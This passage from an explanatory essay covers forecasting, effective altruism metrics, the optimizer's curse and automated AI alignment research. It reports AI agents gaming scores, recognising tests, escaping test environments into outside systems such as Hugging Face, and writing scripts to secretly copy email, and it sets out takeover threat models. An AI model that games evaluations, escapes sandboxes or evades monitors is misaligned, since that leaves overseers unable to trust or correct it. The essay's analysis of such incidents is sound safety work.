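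The method may be most useful for comparing policies. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a deadly pandemic at 5%, and at 4% if the government immediately doubled its funding for disease monitoring. The difference of one percentage point is their estimate of the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues specify that the policy starts immediately because otherwise the forecast can mislead. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so someone who thinks masks save lives could still expect more deaths if a government requires them.

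They used this approach with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters, who estimated how eleven policies and two combinations of them would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues say the teams' recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But even in hindsight, we can only make better estimates of the policies' effects, because nobody observed the same country with and without each policy.

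### When organisations measure each other's opinions

Reciprocal scoring deliberately checks opinions against other opinions. Milan Griffes, a critic within the effective altruism movement, argued that many of its organisations do something similar unintentionally. In his view, they have plenty of feedback, but it tracks the opinions and decisions of others in the community instead of what happens in the world.

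His examples included Giving What We Can, which counted people who had pledged to donate; 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which counted advice calls and changes of career plan; and the Against Malaria Foundation, which counted the nets it distributed instead of measuring the change in malaria in those areas. He thought capable people get drawn into a system whose incentives lead away from reality, and he didn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He also endorsed a commenter's suggestion that organisations avoid feedback partly because their staff expect blame for bad results.

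The bed-net example shows that feedback on outcomes can be missing even where it is possible. It is also the least worrying example, because others have already tested whether nets reduce malaria in randomised trials. If the nets go to places similar to those in the trials and people sleep under them, the number of nets is a reasonable proxy for lives saved. Nobody has run a comparable trial of whether a career change reduces existential risk.

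The organisations replied that Griffes had mistaken their most visible numbers for their whole evaluation. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours said the organisation uses calls only as an early indicator, after checking that they track later career changes. It looks for the few changes that matter most, interviews the people involved and others who can judge their work, and makes a rough estimate of the impact. It had recently used outside interviewers to reduce the pressure on people to give flattering answers. He estimated that evaluation takes 5–10% of the team's time.

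Giving What We Can also tracks how much its members give. It prefers to count members who keep their pledges because one billionaire can distort a year's total. That reason is sensible, and these replies answer the charge that the organisations just count whatever is easy. But when an adviser's client goes to work on preventing extinction, the people who "can judge their work" are usually others in the same field, so the evaluation depends on opinion, however carefully the interviewers collect it.

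Griffes pressed this point most strongly about Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to donate. Its defenders explained that it multiplies the money it moves by the estimated effectiveness of the charities that receive it, and that it re-evaluates those charities about every two years. Griffes answered that predicting what a charity will achieve is different from checking afterwards what the money did. The difference matters most for existential risk. Suppose an evaluator estimates that every $1 million for a research programme lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten million, and donations rise from $1 million in the first year to $5 million in the fifth. The reported impact grows fivefold, even if the original estimate was a hundred times too high.

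## What AI safety work can now test

In 2015, Kaufman's example of work with almost no feedback was proving theorems about AI systems that nobody had built. Researchers now have capable systems to experiment on. They can count how often a model lies under pressure, retrain it, and count again the same day, then check whether the same training works on a larger model. They can also read records of what AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have done on real computer networks.

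Safety researchers still can't observe how an AI system would behave once people had lost the power to correct it, or count the catastrophes their work prevents. The new experiments therefore answer Kaufman only to the extent that today's models are a good guide to much more powerful ones.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. An alignment failure is a case in which a model doesn't behave as its designers intend. The study covered ten of them:

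| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when pressured |
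| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently instead of signalling what it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model worked in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results, and they repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

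The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Made-up fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

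Scores rose for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of ten wins would be 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that the training had an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better than no training on almost every failure in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

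When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. This fits Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's advice to rely on several signs at once.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final judgement on suspected cheating, so the count could omit any kind of cheating that this model fails to recognise.

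### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

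The comparison favours the agents. The people submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it benefits from luck. If every method really closed 40% of the gap and random scoring error had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 150 would score about 53% on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas.

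Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind. This suggests the agents didn't need people to tell them where to begin. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, the step Kaufman worried about.

The comparison does support Kaufman's belief in feedback loops. The agents typically needed hours of scored attempts to overtake people who received no scores. A fairer experiment would let the people see their scores and try again, which would help separate the benefit of feedback from any difference in ability.

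An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that researchers already know how to measure. This restriction is important if the most dangerous failures are ones that nobody has yet measured.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model than the small ones in their main experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 solutions scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The 65% is weaker evidence of a general improvement because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score in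 this run, whereas Petri was an independent check in the main experiments.

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations that tempt it, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will see misbehaviour in 1% of them. They retrain the model and the rate falls to 0.2%. The training may have lowered the real rate from 5% to 1%, or it may have left the real rate at 5% and taught the model to recognise 96% of tests. Both would produce a test rate of 0.2%, so the researchers can't tell from that rate which one happened.

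Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased this recognition. A check like this can miss recognition that doesn't show in what the model writes.

An incident in October 2026 suggests the problem is real. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, the research firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution and returned to the real one. These agents didn't behave better for having recognised the copy, but a model that can tell a copy from the original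 could behave differently in each.

Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In the main experiments, five agents could try about 150 methods within 48 hours because each method took about 30 minutes to train. If each trial took a week, they would need 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research could then fall behind research on making models more capable, where feedback is easier to get.

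Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a worse possibility, in which AI agents produce safety research that looks compelling but contains serious errors unnoticed by people or other agents. The developers would then fail to align their next system but believe that they had succeeded. This could happen without any sabotage by the agents, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Kaufman made the same complaint about the mathematicians.

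Even a real improvement in a model's behaviour might not lower the overall risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give its users, whether or not the system was under control. In his view, alignment work makes AI products more attractive and so brings that power sooner. His example is training on human feedback, which made ChatGPT more polite and contributed to its commercial success. If he is right, a laboratory could improve every score in the study and still make a catastrophe more likely. People who think the main danger is loss of control will weigh the same improvement differently, and the scores can't resolve that disagreement.

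### The argument that the decisive attempt comes only once

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties the "first critical try" to the moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. People can switch a model off after an ordinary safety test, but they could no longer do so at that point. Nobody can fully rehearse that moment, because a rehearsal that gave the systems this ability would be the critical try itself.

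Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that people will reach this point with methods that experience hasn't yet corrected. He compares those methods to the sigmoid function, which most early neural networks used to set how strongly each unit responds to its input. A sigmoid passes on at most a quarter of the training signal at each layer, so less than a millionth may remain after ten layers, leaving aside the strength of the connections. ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the first methods for aligning a superhuman system to be like sigmoids. He doesn't claim that people would fail to solve the problem if they had 100 years.

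Paul Christiano, who developed the training method in Nielsen's example, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

Carlsmith similarly replies that developers might, for example, catch an AI system attempting to take over and learn from that. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in safer but sufficiently similar settings. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and came back. The Moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing, but an AI system might behave differently in the two settings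 if it can tell whether people are still able to stop it. Carlsmith recognises that doubts about this sort of practice are a core part of the concern.

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes that developers rely less on getting alignment right at the start and give top priority to building and testing safeguards that let them notice and correct a misaligned model. These safeguards are easier to test than alignment itself, since researchers could train known faults into a model and count how many the safeguards detect. But the safeguards would still have to catch a real fault before the model became able to resist correction.

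If people can learn gradually, methods that work on one generation of models should usually keep working on the next. New failures should first appear in mild forms, and developers should have time to understand them before building much stronger models. Yudkowsky's argument would gain support if methods often stopped working without warning as models improved, or if models behaved worse when they believed nobody could correct them.

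Researchers could test part of this by freezing a set of safety methods and applying them to the next generation of models. Suppose, with invented figures, that each method has a 90% chance of still working if the gradual view is right and a 60% chance if the pessimistic view is right. If nine out of ten methods still work, that result is about 9.6 times as likely under the gradual view as under the pessimistic one. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on larger models, which is a small result of this kind, although those models were not a new generation.

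But a pessimist might expect the methods to fail only once a system gains a decisive advantage. Earlier successes are just as likely on that view as on the gradual one, so the ratio stays at 1 however many there are. Yudkowsky (2016) saw this difficulty in an exchange with Christiano, who hoped they could agree that their dispute was empirical. Yudkowsky worried that nobody would be able to test it before the critical stage. If a simple system misbehaved, Christiano might say that a more capable one would outgrow the fault, and Yudkowsky would reply that the world might end first.

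The gradual view also depends on having enough time between failures to learn from each one. If developers take six months to understand a failure but build a much stronger system every four months, they will keep applying each lesson too late. Nielsen makes this objection to people who expect humanity to deal with AI's problems as they arise, as it did with damage to the ozone layer. He accepts that this will work well in the short term, and expects people who worry about extinction to keep seeming wrong for a while. Because he too predicts these early successes, solved problems would count against his view only if solutions kept pace as systems became much more capable.

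### Whether theory could settle it

Nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, but a mathematical model is a possible substitute. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what such a model would need. It considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction, but takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

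They explain their method with an example in which someone argues that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this argument, even if the model is accurate in every other way. An inaccurate model could be informative as long as the Moon moves in it.

The argument that a powerful AI agent would cause human extinction rests on three more claims. The first is that people can't specify everything they value, so the agent's goal will be slightly wrong. The second is that almost anything can serve as a resource, so the agent has a reason to take apart the surroundings humans need to live. The third is that restrictions won't contain the agent, because it can act through people, copy itself, disable the restrictions or do something its designers never foresaw.

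An informative model must include whatever makes each step of the argument plausible. It can't have an action simply labelled "harm", because the argument depends on harm being hard to define. Some outcomes must represent extinction, and the agent must be able to dismantle almost anything and have at least one of the ways around restrictions. The model must also come from a serious attempt to describe reality.

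A rigorous answer requires a model that researchers can also solve. Kovarik and colleagues require that an outstanding team of experts be able to find a near-optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is near-optimal. Experts can do this for some variants of poker. The real world meets every condition except this one, and the conditions that make a model more relevant tend to make it harder to solve. Experiments could require increasingly powerful AI, which would add to the risk if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

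Kovarik and colleagues suggest that every informative model may be too complex to solve, but they haven't shown this. Mathematicians may also invent better tools, as they did with calculus, which made the motion of rockets and moons much easier to predict. Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. Reactor engineers do this when they estimate the risk of a meltdown, though they still have to work out how the parts combine. If Kovarik and colleagues are right, their conclusion favours neither side, because no model we can solve would prove or refute the argument for extinction. Supporters and critics would both have to decide what to do in the meantime.

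Nielsen compares the dispute to early climate science. Leading scientists such as Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about whether human activity could warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached a consensus only after decades more of observation. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models. Unlike the climate, a system much more intelligent than people might also do something decisive that they can't predict.

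### The incidents of 2026

The smaller failures that Christiano and Carlsmith hoped to learn from have started to happen outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

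IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Anthropic found three similar cases in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). The company then paused some training and evaluations, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). It later found a fourth case, as Muncaster reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

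In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. This was its second pause in three months, and it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer.

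OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which allowed them to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

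Deliberate escape attempts are a good way to learn because they produce many failures with little harm, much as monthly tests do for a reactor's generators, and OpenAI can repeat them after each repair. But the company concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while concealing this from its monitors, so harder routes may exist.

Outsiders have confirmed less. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several new weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

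Companies have so far shown that they can find and repair particular faults, but not that their agents misbehave less often. OpenAI's September incident came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, although the company had already paused and investigated once. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that total depends on how thoroughly it searched. Suppose agents perform three times as many tasks as before, misbehave half as often per task, and investigators detect twice the share of incidents. Recorded incidents would triple even though each task had become safer. To measure progress, companies would need to publish how many tasks their agents performed and search the records in the same way each time.

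The time a company takes to notice an incident would be a more useful measure. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion about eight days after it started. If its monitoring is improving, the delay should be shorter in later incidents.

A public count could also become less complete. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California and other states are suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures. Such lawsuits may encourage companies to take more care but also to disclose less. People can also blame AI for events it didn't cause. After a series of outages in November, the US Secretary of Homeland Security suggested that superintelligence might be responsible, but investigators traced them to ordinary technical problems.

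A repair can also cause a new fault. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour arose from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions. Following such instructions is one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues' agents worked on. A benchmark that measured only that failure could have shown an improvement while the new problem developed.

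It is harder to judge how close these incidents came to a catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls them "significant loss of control events". A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July agents fit that description for a few days, but people regained control. The agents were apparently aiming to do well in a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were aiming for power over people.

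Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He was describing what agents could do, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. As with false alarms and nuclear war, the incidents of 2026 provide evidence about how often agents exceed their limits, but much less about the chance that such an event would escalate beyond recovery. That chance may change with each new generation of models.

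## What is lost when errors go uncorrected

The claim about methods is that people who never see outcomes estimate badly and keep using poor methods. They have worse estimates when choosing a cause today, and over the following years they can't find and drop the choices that failed. A donor who makes only one gift suffers just from the bad estimates, but an organisation that makes grants for decades suffers from both problems.

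### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Critics of catastrophe prevention need a reason to expect unchecked estimates to be too high, and *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) provides one. Even if each estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because it was overestimated, so people who choose it should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

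*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, reproduces a simple example. An analyst estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred, so the highest estimate becomes less trustworthy as more options are considered.

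The problem is smaller when some options are better than others. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54. The 2006 paper gave this disappointment as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out the mistake, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published the correct figures the following February. Readers could catch this error because anyone can rerun a simulation, but they have no such check on an estimate of how much a treaty lowers the risk of extinction over a century.

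If the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though that estimate is probably too high. The curse can lead to bad choices when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose ten programmes are equally good, and evaluators can typically estimate five of them to within a factor of three but the other five only to within a factor of 100. One of the badly measured programmes will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time, and that estimate will typically be about 200 times too high. Similarly, when someone compares bed nets with several plans for preventing extinction, the plan with the highest estimate may rank first because its effect is hard to measure.

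### How far to move an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is a form of shrinkage, a technique statisticians already knew. It moves an uncertain estimate towards what is typical of its class, and moves less reliable estimates further. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes a paper that applied the same kind of analysis to much the same problem, and that the post's writer helped to publish a year after Smith and Winkler's.

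In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained the idea with restaurant reviews. One restaurant has 3 reviews that average 5 stars, and another has 200 that average 4.75. Most people would sensibly prefer the second. The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. A programme to prevent a one-time catastrophe never gets a review of its final result, so its score would stay at the average unless other evidence could take the place of reviews.

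For most estimates there is no number of reviews to count. The general formula, for errors and true values that follow a bell curve, is

weight on the estimate = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

The prior variance measures how much programmes of this kind really differ, and the error variance measures how unreliable the estimate is. The rest of the weight goes to the typical value for these programmes.

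Charities differ in effectiveness by large factors, so it makes sense to apply the formula to orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose an evaluator estimates that a programme is 100 times as effective as the typical one, which is two orders of magnitude. If programmes in its class vary with a standard deviation of one order, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of two orders, the weight on the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The evaluator should therefore expect the programme to be 0.4 orders above typical, or about 2.5 times as effective.

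| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Median after shrinkage | Mean after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 80% | 40 | 68 |
| One order | 50% | 10 | 38 |
| Two orders | 20% | 2.5 | 21 |
| No estimate at all | 0% | 1 | 14 |

The programme with the most reliable estimate is about 16 times as good as the one with the least reliable estimate when we compare medians, but only about three times as good when we compare means. The means are higher than the medians because a few programmes in such a class are enormously effective. After the least reliable estimate, the programme still has a 3.7% chance of being more than 100 times as good as the typical one, and that chance accounts for about 61% of its mean.

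Someone who maximises expected value should use the mean, and so should discount the unreliable estimate much less than the median suggests, but still a lot. A programme known to be exactly 21 times as good as the typical one would be just as good a choice as the programme with the unreliable estimate, though its own estimate would be only a fifth as high.

As an estimate of 100 gets less reliable, the expected value falls towards the class average of 14, but never below it. Poor measurement therefore can't make a programme worse than the average of its class. Critics who think unmeasured work is nearly worthless need evidence that the class is poor.

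### How sceptical the starting point should be

Karnofsky's own example used a harsher starting point. He assumed that the value of a person's actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that an action has a value of *X*, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The formula gives the action an expected value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so more extravagant claims deserve less attention.

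Karnofsky used this result against Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people if refused. Even if the stranger's claim is assumed to be 99.99% likely to be false, the remaining 0.01% multiplied by a large enough harm still justifies paying. Karnofsky concluded that people who multiply a bold estimate by a figure such as 1% or 10% usually aren't being cautious enough.

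The result depends on the bell curve, where a value ten standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 10²³ cases. By contrast, in the table's made-up class, about one programme in 44 is at least 100 times as good as the typical one. If someone claimed that a programme in that class was ten billion times as good as typical, with an error of ten orders of magnitude, its mean after shrinkage would be about 17 times the typical value. The claim would barely change the estimate, so the programme would keep roughly the average value of its class instead of falling to almost nothing.

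In a comment on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should shrink their estimates but disputed the shape of the starting distribution. He noted that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes doesn't fit a lognormal distribution, since some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost. He also thought Karnofsky had confused whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it. Karnofsky's argument is about calculation, so a donor can accept it without being risk-averse.

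Another commenter, David Barry, calculated how much the spread of the starting distribution matters. He took an estimate of about $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the best 5% of charities treating a certain disease. If the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of only 10, the typical cost is about $260. Two donors could therefore accept the same $100 estimate but disagree by a factor of 17 about how much a charity they hadn't examined spends to save a life.

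Researchers can investigate more health charities and measure how much their effects vary. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) objects that the Bayesian remedy, which adjusts an estimate towards a prior, is often unrealistic and that it is a mistake to treat all uncertainty as precise probabilities. The objection is strongest for existential risk, where nobody has measured the true effect of even one programme, let alone how much effects vary across programmes. But a donor who refuses to choose a prior still has to decide how far to trust the estimate, and taking it at face value is also an assumption.

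### Evidence that unproven causes disappoint

Peter Hurford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, argued for starting out sceptical of causes that lack data on their results, because even causes with data have looked far better in early estimates than after further checking. One estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind it, and correcting them raised the figure to $326.43. GiveWell had also estimated that VillageReach, once its top charity, saved a life for under $1,000, but later investigation left it unsure whether the charity had any effect.

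His examples are evidence of the optimiser's curse, because GiveWell chose these charities for their high estimates. They don't show how often programmes fail. The sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that evaluations of large social programmes find, on average, no net effect. But he also suggested that people evaluate only the programmes that are likely to fail. Nobody runs a trial to find out whether food prevents starvation, so the record of trials leaves out some of the most obvious successes.

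Hurford also compared speculative causes to a lottery with a $2 ticket, a $100 prize and unknown odds. He wouldn't want to play even if he knew that the chance of winning was between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. A ticket breaks even at 1 in 50. If the two extremes were equally likely, the average chance would be about 1 in 19 and the ticket would be worth $5.33, so the range alone doesn't justify refusing. Hurford would have to either dislike unknown odds for their own sake or have a reason to think that the true odds were near the bottom of the range. The record of falling estimates might be such a reason.

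### Replies on behalf of existential risk work

Critics on LessWrong replied that shrinkage doesn't defeat the case for reducing existential risk, because Karnofsky's examples used extreme starting points. In "Charity Doomsday Argument", Carl Shulman argued that a sufficiently sceptical starting point has an absurd consequence. If humanity could have an enormous future, anyone who noticeably lowered the chance of extinction would do far more good than usual. A donor who is almost certain that no donation can do so much good must be almost certain either that nobody can affect the risk or that humanity has only a small future. It would be strange to reach either conclusion just from the typical results of charities.

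The philosopher Nick Beckstead thought the argument failed if donors counted all the later effects of ordinary charity. Saving a child's life today also changes the future, perhaps by speeding up economic development. If the future is very large, these effects could be very large too, and a donor could accept that without assuming humanity is doomed. Efforts aimed directly at existential risk could still be better than other kinds of work, but they would no longer be astronomically better than all of them.

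Beckstead also argued that listing past interventions that did enormous good doesn't refute the sceptics. Some shares rise a hundredfold, but that doesn't show that anybody could have picked them in advance. A critic of a sceptical starting point has to show that people who used the evidence well at the time would have expected such a large benefit.

Beckstead was responding to a LessWrong writer who suggested asking what share of existential risk a donation removes, instead of how many years of life it saves. This writer guessed that direct work would still be better than indirect work, because few people were trying to influence the main causes of the risk and most of them hadn't thought carefully about it. This argument from neglect is reasonable, but the writer called it vague and sketchy. It also assumes that newcomers would think more carefully than the people already working on the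 risk, which nobody can check against outcomes.

Both sides accepted that existential risk deserved some attention. Beckstead pointed out that reducing global catastrophic risks was one of the priorities of GiveWell Labs, the branch of GiveWell that looked for new causes. He read Karnofsky's argument as showing only that speculative calculations can't establish that this work is the best use of money.

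### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Karnofsky later recommended a less mathematical way of handling unreliable estimates. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each quantity and accepts the result. A cluster thinker considers several perspectives, such as the calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of any that is very uncertain.

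He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker allows for error by cutting the estimate for vaccination to a quarter and the estimate for space research to 1/8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. The cluster thinker counts the space charity's lead as one point in its favour, but gives more weight to the vaccination charity's better organisation, its support among experts and the record of similar charities. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another would count no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

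Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions from cluster thinking. One missing or badly estimated quantity can ruin a long calculation. For example, the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics had ten steps, each of which he gave a probability of 50–80%. If the true probability of one step were one in 100,000, his overall estimate would be far too high. Successful forecasters combine several models and distrust any that gives a wildly different answer. And a drunk person shouldn't rely on a clever calculation when deciding whether to jump from a height, because drink also impairs their ability to correct the calculation.

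A limit of this kind resembles shrinkage when the error grows along with the claim, since a bigger claim then adds almost nothing. It works badly when the large number is reliable. In the example of a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people, that number is clearly far larger than the 435 people the nets would save, but it is doubtful how much a programme lowers the probability of the catastrophe. A donor who limits the weight of the whole argument discards good information about the stakes along with bad information about the programme.

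Cluster thinking also depends on feedback that someone has already received. The record of similar projects helps only if people observed the outcomes, and expert opinion helps only if something has made the experts likely to be right. Agreement between perspectives adds little if they all draw on the same few untested assumptions. Suppose sixteen people estimate the programme in the table, each with an error of two orders of magnitude. If their errors are independent, their average has an error of half an order of magnitude and should get a weight of 80%. That weight falls to 32% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they read the same books.

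Karnofsky recommended cluster thinking mainly for the final choice. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, which makes assumptions visible and produces unfamiliar ideas. He had at first dismissed several arguments as naive, including some about the worst global catastrophic risks, but took them more seriously after learning how much research had gone into them. A strict limit on uncertain arguments could have prevented people from doing that research.

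### When expert judgement deserves trust

Both shrinkage and cluster thinking require some idea of how reliable an expert's judgement is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues from quick and clear feedback.

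Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retold the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicions but didn't wash his hands, so he infected them. Every new case made him more confident. People who work on catastrophe prevention could make a similar mistake if they promoted an idea and then judged it by how many colleagues adopted it.

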